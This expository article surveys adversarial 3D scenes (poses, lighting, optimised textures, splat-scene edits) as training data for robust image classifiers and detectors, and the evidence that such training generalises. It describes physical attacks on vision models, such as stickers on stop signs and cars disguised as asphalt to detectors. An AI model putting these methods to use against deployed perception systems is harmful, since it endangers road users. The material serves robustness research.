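# Adversarially Generated 3D Scenes as Training Data for Robust Vision Systems

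## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Inception-v3, a Google program that labels photographs, recognises a school bus from the front but mislabels the same bus when it is flipped over. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, found this using a 3D computer model of a bus that they could render at any angle. Real photographs of objects in unusual positions caused the same kind of error. Vehicles at odd angles received labels including bobsled, punching bag and parachute, according to *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* (Kunz, 2019), an account written for Adobe Research, where one of the researchers worked.

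Errors like these suggest a way to make training data. In a 3D scene, numbers called scene parameters set the camera position, the lighting, and the object's shape and surface pattern. A program can search for parameters that make a given model err, render the resulting images, and add them with correct labels to the model's training data. The claim is that this makes the model more robust, meaning that its answers stay correct under a wider range of conditions. The method is appealing because the supply of scenes is unlimited and labeling takes almost no work, since whoever put a bus in the scene knows that the image shows a bus. But the claim combines several smaller claims, and an experiment can support one without testing the others.

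### Models, and inputs that make them err

A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for every class in its training data. The class with the highest probability becomes the image's label. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, usually choose among 1,000 classes. A detector has to find every object in the image, draw a box around each and label the box. It can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier, such as by mislabeling a pedestrian, misplacing the box or returning no box at all. The usual score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 1, and all of these errors lower it.

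An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. Researchers made the early ones by changing pixels. In 2013, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google Brain changed a picture of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network labelled it an ostrich.

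The slightness is part of the definition. Let $x$ be the image, as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and $dx$ the change. In the most common version the attacker may use any change in which no single value moves by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$:

$$\|dx\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.03$, for instance, every colour value of every pixel may shift by up to 3% of the full range in either direction. The attacker works out which direction raises the model's error for each value, and moves the value that way. The limit is meant to keep the label correct, because a picture of a bus still shows a bus if nobody can see the change. It is a rough safeguard, though. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a university textbook, that moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person but counts as a large change in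 a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

### From pixels to objects

An attacker who can change the pixels of an image on its way from a car's camera to its computer has already broken into the car. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that such an attacker might as well change the prediction directly, and they suspect that work on purely digital attacks addresses "a non-existent problem". By contrast, anyone can reach a stop sign in the street. In 2017, according to Communications of the ACM, a team at the University of Michigan put coloured stickers on a stop sign, and a network mistook it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

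A printed pixel attack can still mislead a classifier when the camera faces it almost straight on, but the effect tends to vanish once the angle, lighting or camera noise changes. Solid objects are even harder to attack, because a new viewpoint changes which parts of the surface are visible. To account for these changes, an attacker needs a renderer, a program that turns scene parameters into an image. Unlike an ordinary renderer, which produces only the image, a differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel would change if each parameter changed slightly, so a search can trace a model's error back through the image to the scene.

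Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the renderer inside the search. They took a 3D model of a turtle, kept its shape, and looked for a surface pattern that would make Inception-v3 label it a rifle, a target they had picked at random. At each step their program drew the turtle in a batch of random poses and adjusted the pattern to raise the average score of "rifle" over the whole batch. With $x$ for the original pattern, $x'$ for the altered one and $t$ for one random way of drawing it, they maximised

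$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(\text{rifle} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x), t(x'))\big]$$

The first term rewards a pattern that works on average over the poses. The second subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for visible colour differences $d$ between the altered turtle and the original. For a version meant for printing, they also varied the lighting, the camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

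Then they 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from different sides. Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. It had labelled a print without the altered pattern correctly every time. The attack was less successful on a baseball meant to be labelled "espresso", with 59 photographs given that label, 31 given another wrong label, and 10 labelled correctly. They wrote in one caption that the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", which overstates the result, and they chose the viewpoints by walking around the object rather than sampling at random. Still, a pattern that a program had found using only rendered images also fooled the classifier on a physical object.

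The turtle's pattern is an adversarial texture. The flipped bus example changes only the position of the object or camera. Both are adversarial scenes, meaning that someone has searched for scene parameters that make a given model err on the rendered image without changing the correct label.

### Training against the worst scene

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to raise its own error. Mucsányi and colleagues give the standard formula for pixels, in which the search runs over the change $dx$. Putting a rendered scene in place of the altered photograph gives

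$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,y)}\Big[\max_{\phi \in \Phi_o} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(R(\phi)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $o$ is an object, say a particular bus, and $y$ is its label. $\Phi_o$ is the set of allowed scenes containing that object, $\phi$ is one of them, and the renderer $R$ draws it. The model $f$ with weights $\theta$ labels the picture, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong that label is. The goal is to choose the weights that minimize the average error over all objects, with each object shown in the allowed scene where the model does worst.

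The formula depends heavily on $\Phi_o$. For pixels, a small $\epsilon$ limits what the attacker may do. Scenes have no comparable number, because a large change, such as turning a bus 180 degrees, can leave the object's label unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose which camera positions, lights and patterns to allow, and any guarantee covers only the scenes in that set.

In practice the maximum is also only approximate. The error goes up and down irregularly as a scene changes, so a search can find a bad scene but cannot guarantee that it is the worst one. A model can therefore score well on a robustness test just because the search was weak.

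Replacing the inner maximum in the formula with an average over $\Phi_o$ provides a control experiment. The model then trains on random renders, which are images of the same objects with parameters drawn at random. This is ordinary data augmentation, which takes no account of where the model errs. The maximum distinguishes adversarial scenes from a large set of varied images, and it is also the expensive part of the method.

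The amount of computation depends on how often the search runs. Taken literally, the formula requires a new search at every training step. If each search takes $T$ steps, every batch of images needs $T+1$ forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one. With ten search steps, training takes at least eleven times as much computation, and Mucsányi and colleagues add that the harder problem may also need more rounds of training. Scenes must also be rendered during the search. Without a differentiable renderer, the search can estimate the effect of each parameter by nudging it up and down and rendering the scene both times. Alcorn and colleagues ran such a search over nine parameters for 100 steps, which comes to about 1,800 images for a single adversarial pose.

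A fixed set takes much less computation because the search runs only once, against a finished model. Training then proceeds as usual on the old data plus the new images. Alcorn and colleagues added poses to the ImageNet photographs this way. However, the images are hard for the old weights. As training changes the weights, those scenes may become easy while the model starts making new errors on scenes the set doesn't contain.

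A refreshed set is a compromise that repeats the search at intervals as the model changes. The number of renders grows with each refresh. At 1,800 images per search, finding a fixed set of 10,000 adversarial scenes takes 18 million renders, and searching for the whole set five times takes 90 million. The finished model needs the same amount of computation to run however its training data was made. Every version, including random renders, also needs 3D objects to start with, and Kunz quotes the Auburn and Adobe researchers as calling a large collection of adversarial 3D examples "costly and labor-intensive" to create.

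### Attackers and accidents

Researchers propose the same kind of training for the flipped bus and the printed turtle, but the two problems differ. Buses overturn in crashes, without anyone trying to mislead a classifier, and the car behind still has to stop. The turtle's pattern would never arise by accident; people with full access to the classifier's weights optimised it. Mucsányi and colleagues place strange poses between the two problems and say that intention separates them, since the same search can produce an attack or reveal a natural situation that the model should handle.

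Attacks and accidents call for different measurements. For attacks, the relevant measure is accuracy in the worst scene an attacker can create. It doesn't matter how rare that scene would otherwise be, because the attacker will create it deliberately. For accidents, the measure is accuracy across the conditions in which cameras are actually used, with extra weight on those where an error would hurt someone.

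The min-max formula suits the attacker's case. If a model holds up in the worst scene in $\Phi_o$, it holds up in all of them, and a good average result does not guarantee this. For accidents the same caution may be excessive, and the model may use capacity on scenes that nobody will encounter. Plain renders based on a good guess about the weather, angles and traffic a camera will face could work better, though they come with no guarantee. Mucsányi and colleagues hold that neither approach is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. So a study that shows a gain against optimised camouflage has not shown a gain in fog, or vice versa.

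### Five conditions and a price

For the claim to hold in the sense that would matter to someone building a vision system, five things have to be true.

1. The scenes keep their labels and are physically possible. A search that rewards error will happily accept a camera pressed against a bus's side panel, where the picture is a yellow rectangle and no person could name the object either. Training on such images with the label "school bus" teaches the model something false or useless. Alcorn and colleagues themselves regard assigning a class to an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

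2. The gain reaches held-out objects, that is, 3D objects of a known class that the training did not use. The average in the formula runs over the objects someone has bought or built, and these can be few: the main collection in *Strike (with) a Pose* has 30, one for each class. A model that has met one bus from every side may have learned that bus.

3. The gain exceeds what equally many random renders give. Otherwise the search has bought nothing. Even this comparison is kind to the adversarial side, because it matches the number of training images and leaves out the work of finding them. On the arithmetic above, the computing effort behind one adversarial pose could have drawn some 1,800 random ones.

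4. The gain appears in photographs or physical tests. Renders have their own regularities of light, surface and background, and a model can become robust to rendered buses only. The turtle does not settle this. It shows that an attack can pass from renderer to world, but an attacker needs one pattern that works, while a defence has to hold against whatever turns up.

5. The gain holds against attacks that the training did not include. An attack family comprises all attacks that alter the same thing, such as pixels, viewpoint, lighting or surface pattern. Training against adversarial viewpoints gives no guarantee about stickers, since stickers lie outside the set that the search covered. This condition weighs most where there is an attacker, who is free to switch families.

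Adversarial training on pixels tends to lower clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test images that nobody has attacked. Andrew Ilyas, one of the turtle's makers, explains in Communications of the ACM that the training forces a network to ignore faint patterns that are easy to tamper with but carry information about the class. He adds that the loss is "not necessarily a bad thing", because the lower figure may be a truer measure if people expect networks to recognise things the way they do themselves. His explanation may not apply to scenes, because an unusual view of a bus is still a true picture of a bus. Training on such views might barely reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, or might even improve it. It might also leave the network less capacity for recognising upright buses, which are nearly all the buses on the road. A robustness figure therefore means little without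 the clean accuracy before and after training.

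## What an adversarial 3D scene is and how one is found

A search for an adversarial scene may vary three numbers or tens of thousands. Three can describe a clear or hazy sky with the sun somewhere in it, while the corner points of a detailed 3D model run to tens of thousands. Either way, the program looks for parameters that change the model's answer. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, define the target as the smallest such change. With $\phi$ for the current scene parameters, $R$ for the renderer and $f$ for the model, they look for

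$$\min_{\pi}\; \nu(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(R(\phi+\pi)) \neq f(R(\phi))$$

where $\pi$ is the change and $\nu$ measures its size. The definition is adapted from the one for pixels, and it fits scenes less well. Pixel changes all have the same unit, whereas $\nu$ has to add degrees of rotation to metres and colour values. Jain and colleagues concede in a footnote that no single measure may suit all of them. The correct label is also missing from the formula, on the assumption that a small change leaves it alone. Alcorn and colleagues dropped the size limit and let objects turn through a full circle. That exposes more errors, but someone then has to check separately that the label still holds.

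### What a search can change

**Camera and object pose.** Six numbers fix the pose of a rigid object, three for its position and three for its rotation. Moving the camera around a parked bus gives much the same views as turning the bus, apart from the light and the background. Pose changes mostly model accidents, like the overturned bus. For the typical object that Alcorn and colleagues tested, turning it just 8 to 10 degrees about one axis was enough to change a correct label to a wrong one.

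**Lighting.** *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes the light around an object with 49 coefficients for each of three colours, or 147 numbers. Most settings of those numbers give coloured light that no sky produces, so a search over all of them models an attacker with a projector. The researchers also ran a search restricted to daylight, with one number for haze and two for the sun's direction, to model errors that occur by accident. They still found scenes that fooled the classifier, but it was harder with only three numbers to vary.

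**Geometry.** The shape of a 3D model is a mesh of triangles, and a search can move their corners. Liu and colleagues first divided their meshes until each had more than 10,000 corners. Moving the corners models someone manufacturing a deceptive object. Wear and dents also change an object's shape by accident, but a search that moves every corner independently is unlikely to produce anything like a dent. Alcorn and colleagues add that these movements are so small that no part of the surface appears or disappears. They therefore change the picture much as a new texture would.

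An optimised surface texture models a deliberate attack. In *On Multiview Robustness of 3D Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, So and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a grey running shoe from photographs and adjusted its texture until Inception-v3 mislabeled it from all 64,800 viewpoints at whole-degree positions around it. The search used only 7,200 of those views. The texture accounts for only part of the result, because Inception-v3 had already mislabeled the unaltered shoe from 35% of the viewpoints. A search over plain car colours, by contrast, can model ordinary traffic, since real cars come in many colours.

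**Placement of several objects.** Jain and colleagues changed the positions, orientations and colours of cars in a synthetic street until a detector missed a grey car in the immediate foreground. Such layouts usually arise by accident, though someone could stage one. The search also needs a rule against impossible layouts. In *Adversarially Tuned Scene Generation*, Veeravasarapu, Rothkopf and Visvanathan (2017) built a generator of city streets and added a penalty of $e^{1000L}-1$ for every pair of objects, where $L$ is their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is 1.7 for an overlap of 0.001 and about 22,000 for 0.01, which lets cars touch but keeps them from merging.

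The street generator's weather settings control the density of particles in the air and how strongly they scatter light. In the real world, fog and rain occur by chance. Weather is awkward to search because "a small change" has no obvious meaning when the choice is between rain and snow.

The allowed range matters as much as the choice of parameter. Jain and colleagues tested VGG-16, an image classifier, on objects rendered at random rotations. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on the unaltered renders to 83% with rotations of up to 17 degrees either way, and to 58% with up to 43 degrees, without any search for rotations that would fool it. A robustness score therefore means little unless the researchers also report the range.

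### Following the gradient

The more direct way to search is to trace the model's error back through a differentiable renderer. The procedure that trains a neural network gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the renderer gives the effect of each scene parameter on each pixel. Multiplying the two and adding up over the image gives the effect of the parameter on the loss. For a lighting coefficient $U$ and pixels $I_p$, the chain rule reads

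$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial U} = \sum_p \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial U}$$

The program moves $U$ a little in the direction that raises the loss, renders again and repeats.

Liu and colleagues could write an exact expression for the second factor because they describe lighting with spherical harmonics. Light reaches an object from every direction, so the lighting is a brightness pattern on a sphere around it. Spherical harmonics are a standard set of such patterns, and a weighted sum of them can approximate any lighting, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate any sound. They come in bands numbered $l = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, with $2l+1$ patterns in each. Band 0 is uniform light. Each of the three patterns in band 1 is brighter on one side of the sphere and darker on the other, and higher bands have finer detail. Bands 0 to 6 contain 49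 patterns, and the 49 coefficients are their weights.

For a matte surface that reflects a share $\rho$ of the light and faces direction $\mathbf{n}$, the pixel's brightness is then

$$I = \rho \sum_{l,m} U_{l,m}\, c_l\, Y_l^m(\mathbf{n})$$

Here $Y_l^m$ is pattern $m$ of band $l$, $U_{l,m}$ is its weight, and $c_l$ is a fixed number for each band. That number reflects the fact that a matte surface collects light from half the sphere at once and so averages out fine detail. Each weight simply multiplies its own term, so the derivative is

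$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial U_{l,m}} = \rho\, c_l\, Y_l^m(\mathbf{n})$$

For the band-1 pattern that is bright above and dark below, $c_l Y_l^m(\mathbf{n})$ is 1.02 for a surface facing straight up, zero for one facing sideways and −1.02 for one facing down. If a pixel shows a car roof with $\rho = 0.5$, raising the pattern's coefficient by one unit brightens that pixel by 0.51. If the network's backward pass gives −0.8 for this pixel, a brighter roof lowers the loss. Multiplying 0.51 by −0.8 gives −0.41, so the coefficient has to fall for the loss to rise. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficient falls by 0.041, the roof darkens by 0.021, and the predicted loss rises by 0.017. A real search sums this over every pixel and updates all 147 coefficients together. Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten rounds, which took a few seconds. To fool a classifier from several angles under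 one lighting, they added up the gradients from several cameras.

The speed depends on simplifications. The renderer assumes matte surfaces and distant lights, and it follows light only from the source to the object to the camera, so the pictures have no cast shadows or shine. A classifier that learns from these pictures is not trained on cases such as a pedestrian standing in the shadow of a lorry, which is a common lighting problem.

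### Why edges break the gradient

Lighting is the easy case because changing the light doesn't move any surfaces. When an object moves, its outline crosses pixels, and a pixel's colour can jump. Suppose a pixel covers the strip from 10 to 11, with a bus to the left of 10.3 and road to the right. The bus has brightness 0.8 and the road has 0.2. A simple renderer checks only the pixel's centre, at 10.5, and draws road. If the bus moves right by 0.1, the centre still shows road, and the calculated derivative is zero. If it moves by a little more than 0.2, the pixel jumps to 0.8 without the program ever getting a useful slope.

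The average brightness over the whole pixel changes gradually as the bus moves. The bus covers 30% of the strip at first, for an average of 0.38, and 40% after moving 0.1 pixel widths, for an average of 0.44. The correct slope is therefore 0.6 per pixel width, which equals the difference in brightness between the two sides of the edge. Taking more random samples inside the pixel improves the image but doesn't fix the derivative, because the whole change happens on a line of zero width that random samples have no chance of hitting, as *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) explains. *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (Wang, 2024) describes derivatives computed without a correction as generally too biased to use.

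Several methods address this problem. The method in *Differentiable Visual Computing* places extra samples on the edges and compares the colours on either side. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) blends neighbouring pixels wherever an outline passes between their centres, so that the colour changes smoothly as the outline moves, but it can miss outlines when the triangles of a mesh are very small. Other renderers soften the scene itself. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes one design that makes each object most opaque at its centre and increasingly transparent towards its boundary. This gives smooth derivatives but blurs the edges. Researchers can search with a soft renderer and draw the final image with a sharp one, but they then have to confirm that the sharp image still causes the error.

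Liu and colleagues left out the derivatives of visibility. This is reasonable for lighting and for very small movements of a surface, but not for turning a bus over. They list adversarial poses among the things that would need these derivatives.

### Searching without gradients

A search can also treat the renderer and the model as a closed box, changing a parameter and measuring how the loss changes. This works with any renderer, including a commercial game engine. To compare the methods on one parameter, suppose the loss for a bus rolled by an angle $a$ is $1-\cos a$, which is 0 for an upright bus and 2 for one on its roof. The search program doesn't have this formula and can only measure the loss at particular angles.

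Random sampling draws angles and keeps the one with the highest loss. If it draws 50, 130 and 290 degrees, with losses of 0.36, 1.64 and 0.66, it keeps 130. Each draw ignores the previous ones, so the method wastes many trials when errors are rare, but it can't get stuck on a small bump in the loss. Jain and colleagues also tried Halton sampling, which replaces the random draws with a fixed sequence that spreads evenly over the range. They report that finding an effective example this way took five times as many trials.

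Finite differences estimate a slope from two nearby renders. Starting at 60 degrees, the program tries 61 and 59 and gets losses of 0.515 and 0.485, a difference of 0.030 over 2 degrees, or about 0.015 per degree. With a step size of 1,000, the bus rolls another 15 degrees, to 75, and the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.74. Alcorn and colleagues used this method with a spacing of 0.001, and in their comparison it beat both random search and the noisy gradients of a differentiable renderer. They stored each angle as its sine and cosine so that 359 degrees and 1 degree would be treated as close together, which is why their search had nine parameters instead of six. Each parameter adds two renders to every step, so the method works well for poses but is impractical for textures.

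Natural evolution strategies search for a good distribution of settings, where the other methods look for a single setting. The program keeps a mean $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, draws settings $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ with random $\varepsilon$, and estimates the slope from $n$ draws as

$$\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The mean thus moves towards draws with a high loss. With a mean of 60 degrees, a width of 10 and the draws $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = -1$, the program renders the bus at 70 and 50 degrees. The losses are 0.658 and 0.357, and the estimate is $(0.658 - 0.357)/20 = 0.015$. The same step size again moves the mean to 75 degrees. The full method also adjusts the width and scales its steps to that width.

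This method has no advantage over finite differences on a single smooth parameter. It helps when there are many parameters, because the user chooses the number of draws, and when the loss is uneven, because the wide spacing averages over small bumps. It also finds a whole region of bad settings, which is useful for training data because a hundred different bad views help more than one view accurate to a thousandth of a degree. ViewFool, a method for finding adversarial viewpoints, uses this approach and adds a reward for keeping the distribution spread out. Even so, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that ViewFool lacks variety, and ViewFool's successor, GMVFool, uses a mixture of several distributions.

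### Where the scenes come from

All of this requires a 3D scene. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 hand-made models and kept the 30 most realistic, then rendered them against a plain background so that only the object could influence the label. With such models, a program can change shape, texture and lighting separately. However, there are few of them, and they are usually cleaner than real objects.

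Neural radiance fields (NeRFs) made it possible to build the scene from photographs. A NeRF is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the photographs. ViewFool uses NeRFs to search camera positions around objects that have no mesh.

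The reconstruction is weakest in views that the photographs didn't cover. The network has to extrapolate there, and the result may be blurred or contain patches of haze. A search for high loss will tend to end up at these views, because a smeared bus is hard to recognise. The "adversarial viewpoint" may then be a fault in the reconstruction, and training on it teaches the model to label smears. Keeping the camera close to the positions of the original photographs limits this, but it also excludes many of the unusual views the search was meant to find.

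Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of coloured translucent blobs, or splats, each with a position, a size and orientation, an opacity and a set of colour coefficients. The renderer is fast and differentiable. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested how faithful such scenes are by photographing printed adversarial patches in seven real places and comparing the photographs with matching renders. The patches' overall success rate in the renders was 99.3% consistent with the photographs, against 93.5% when they pasted the patch onto a flat image and distorted it. At close range and steep angles, pasting predicted successes that almost never happened. An overall rate can hide errors that cancel out. The method also covers mostly static scenes, so the result is little evidence that renders stay faithful when a car is moved to a new place in the street.

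Moving the car is a problem because each splat stores the colour that the cameras recorded from each direction, and the program doesn't calculate any light. If a search turns the car around, its reflections turn with it, and the shadow of a nearby tree stays on the bonnet. Splats store colour as spherical harmonics, typically with nine coefficients for each colour channel. The renderer of Liu and colleagues also uses spherical harmonics, but its coefficients describe the light that reaches a surface, and the program calculates the colour from that light.

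Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this into an attack in *ComplicitSplat*. They altered the stored colours in a finished splat scene so that a car looked normal from the ground and like asphalt from above, which ordinary paint can't do. They needed neither the original photographs nor access to the detectors they fooled, which matters to anyone who builds training data from downloaded scenes. They also note that earlier attacks, which changed the splats' positions and shapes directly, often left jagged edges and misaligned surfaces. A model could learn to rely on these traces instead of recognising the object.

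Since 2025 researchers have also had generative models propose whole traffic situations. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) starts from a diffusion model, which produces realistic data by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, an attacking vehicle shifts its path to make things harder for the test vehicle. The new path must stay within a limited distance of the proposed one, and both vehicles must obey physical constraints. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) first trains a generator to insert ordinary road users into a scene, then trains it further by rewarding it when an inserted road user leads to a dangerous situation in a simulator.

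These systems supply variety that no one could build by hand, but they generate the positions and movements of vehicles, which a renderer still has to draw. They also look for danger that arises from how vehicles drive. A layout that makes a planner brake too late may contain nothing that a vision model would misrecognise, so it is an adversarial scene for that model only if the rendered images cause errors. Because the systems stay near recorded traffic, they may also be unable to produce possible but very rare layouts, such as an overturned bus across two lanes.

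### Another meaning of "adversarial"

In an older line of work, staying near recorded data was the entire aim, and that work also calls its scenes adversarial. Veeravasarapu and colleagues wanted synthetic streets that resembled real ones. They began by drawing every scene parameter evenly from its permitted range and rendering the results. Then they trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell these renders from real street photographs. Parameter values whose renders passed as real became more likely in the next round:

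$$P_{\text{new}}(\phi) \propto P(\text{real} \mid \phi)\, P_{\text{old}}(\phi)$$

If noon and night start out equally likely, and the discriminator gives noon renders a 60% chance of being real and night renders 20%, noon scenes make up 75% of the next batch. The "adversary" here is the discriminator, and the vision model that will train on the images does not affect which ones are chosen.

The two methods can therefore change the training data in opposite ways. If the target photographs contain few night scenes, tuning by discriminator removes night scenes from the training data, while a search for failures would add them if the model does badly at night. Veeravasarapu and colleagues trained a network to divide street images into regions such as road, vehicle and pedestrian, and tested it on two sets of real images. Training on tuned scenes instead of untuned ones raised its scores by 2.28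 and 3.14 points on a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. This is evidence that typical scenes make better training data than evenly drawn ones. The result does not show whether searching for a model's errors helps, though the title of the work could suggest that it does.

### Whether the label still holds

Jain and colleagues' formula doesn't require the label $y$ to stay correct. It lacks the condition $h(R(\phi)) = y$, where $h$ is whoever decides what an image shows. The renderer can't supply $h$, because the scene file records that the object is a bus but not whether anyone could tell that from the picture.

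An image of a bus from directly below shows axles, pipes and a flat metal floor. Most people would recognise a large vehicle, but few could choose between "school bus", "minibus" and "trailer truck", which are separate classes in Alcorn and colleagues' collection. The scene is therefore valid for a model that has to find vehicles, but doubtful for one that has to name their type. Alcorn and colleagues sampled rotations uniformly from the full circle and required only that the object's centre stay in view, so their search covers many such images.

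The correct output for a mostly hidden object depends on what the system is for. A driving system should put a box around a pedestrian whose head and shoulders show above a parked car, but a classifier that returns one label per image has no right answer if the car fills most of the picture. The renderer can count how many of an object's pixels are visible, so researchers can set a minimum before the search begins. Without a minimum, the search can cause an error just by hiding the object behind a wall.

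The correct label is harder to determine when the texture changes. The turtle made by Athalye and colleagues still looked like a turtle to people, so "rifle" was an error. In one scene by Hull and colleagues, a car seen from above looks like a suitcase. If people also see a suitcase, a classifier that answers "suitcase" has described the image correctly, and training it to answer "car" would teach it to ignore what is visible. But the object is still a car, which matters to a robot that must not hit it. Before they start, researchers have to decide whether the label stands for the object's appearance or the object itself, because that determines whether the scene is a fair test.

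Researchers check labels in several ways, none of them complete. Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object from 36 ordinary views and found that Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. They also matched 116 renders with real photographs. These checks support the quality of the 3D models, but they don't show that a person could name the object in each of the random poses where the classifier failed.

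Jain and colleagues ran an online survey in which 30 participants each looked at 15 adversarial images, named the object and rated how realistic the change looked. Participants named the object correctly 98% of the time, and the average realism score was 6.35 out of 10. The unaltered image appeared next to the altered one for the realism question. If participants could also see the unaltered image while naming the object, the 98% is too high. Jain and colleagues also used automatic scores that measure how similar two images look. These scores can be computed for thousands of images, but they penalise valid changes of viewpoint, since a bus seen from behind looks quite unlike the same bus from the front.

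Human judgement also depends on time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 98.9% of objects in unusual poses when they had unlimited time. They recognised 88.4% when they saw the image for 150 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further processing, and 69.8% at 40 milliseconds. For upright objects, they recognised 90.2% at 40 milliseconds. People can therefore identify most objects in unusual poses if they have time, but fail to recognise many of them at a glance. Raters in an online survey can usually take their time, so their judgements set a more lenient standard for images that a driver might have to interpret in a fraction of a second.

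## Whether the training carries over to new objects

Alcorn and colleagues used seven held-out objects to test whether the training carries over, after measuring how badly classifiers did on their first 30.

### Thirty objects in random poses

For each of the 30 objects, they drew a million random poses at each of three brightness levels and gave the renders to Inception-v3. It labelled 3.09% of them correctly for the median object. The average is higher, about 7%, because Inception-v3 recognised a few objects far more often than the rest. It recognised the umbrella in 49.9% of its poses and the street sign in 26.3%, but the jeep in only 0.3%.

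The 97% error rate depends on the range of poses. The researchers rotated objects through the full circle and placed them up to 28 units from the camera, whereas the ordinary views placed them at 4, 6 or 8 units. At 28 units an object looks less than a third as wide as at 8, and the correct answers clustered among the closer poses. But distance is unlikely to be the main cause, because Inception-v3 was wrong only 4 to 5% of the time when the researchers ran the same sampling on three soccer balls, which look much alike from every side.

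Random sampling is therefore enough to find errors, but it is less effective at producing a particular wrong label. For each object, the researchers made 50 attempts at each of the 50 most frequent wrong labels. Finite differences produced the chosen label in a median of 92% of attempts, random search in 78%, and the gradients of a differentiable renderer in 32%. The last figure is not directly comparable because it comes from a different renderer, whose lighting they had to match by eye.

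AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, mislabeled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabeled with at least 90% confidence. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness, since AlexNet mislabels more than 99% of random poses. The results for YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of photographs, are stronger evidence that some poses are hard for quite different models. On 13 of the objects, YOLOv3 correctly labeled 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognized, but only 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabeled.

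### The same poses in photographs

Alcorn and colleagues made their 116 pairs of photographs and renders by hand to compare the renders with reality. For each pair, they took a photograph from the internet, erased the object with editing software, and rendered a 3D model in its place in the same pose. They tested Inception-v3 on 56 of the pairs, and its top prediction was the same for both images in 71% of them.

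The researchers then collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 mislabels, five for each object, and recreated those poses with the 3D models too. Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders based on photographs of unusual poses. Since it mislabels nearly all random poses, this is little evidence of how closely each render matches its photograph. It got about 45% of the renders right when the photograph looked ordinary, so those 3D models were easier to recognise than the real objects. The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found frames from odd angles that Inception-v3 mislabelled. Because they picked out these failures, the frames don't show how common such failures are.

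### Training on the failures

For the training experiment, the researchers added 30 classes to ImageNet's 1,000, one for each object. Each new class had 1,300 training renders, all showing random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabeled. They trained an AlexNet on this fixed set of 39,000 renders and ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, then compared it with an ordinary pretrained AlexNet on a million new random poses of each object. The seven held-out objects came from seven of the same 30 classes.

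| Median share of random poses | Ordinary AlexNet | AlexNet trained on the renders |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects: wrong label | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Held-out objects: wrong label | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Training objects: wrong with over 70% confidence | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Held-out objects: wrong with over 70% confidence | 48.2% | 33.3% |

On the training objects, the network went from almost always wrong to mostly right. On the held-out objects, its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 10.8%. It also made fewer confident errors on them, which would help a system that can slow down when it is unsure. However, the ordinary AlexNet already made confident errors at a much lower rate on the seven held-out objects than on the 30 training objects, so the two groups differed in some way before the training.

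The retrained network labelled 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Alcorn and colleagues don't give the ordinary AlexNet's score for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show how retraining changed accuracy on these photographs.

### Why it looks like memorising

Each new class contained a single object, so the training gave the network no reason to distinguish school buses in general from the one bus it saw. A shade of yellow or a detail of the paintwork could be enough to identify that bus among the 30 objects from almost any side, but such a cue fails on a bus with different paint. The network correctly labelled 96.7% of the validation images, which were 50 held-out renders of each training object. Splitting the data by image, with the same objects in both sets, would therefore have made the training look successful.

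Alcorn and colleagues point out that the background offered another shortcut. All the renders had the same plain grey background, so the network could use it to rule out the 1,000 photograph classes. A random guess among the remaining 30 classes is right 3.3% of the time, which could account for almost a third of the 10.8%.

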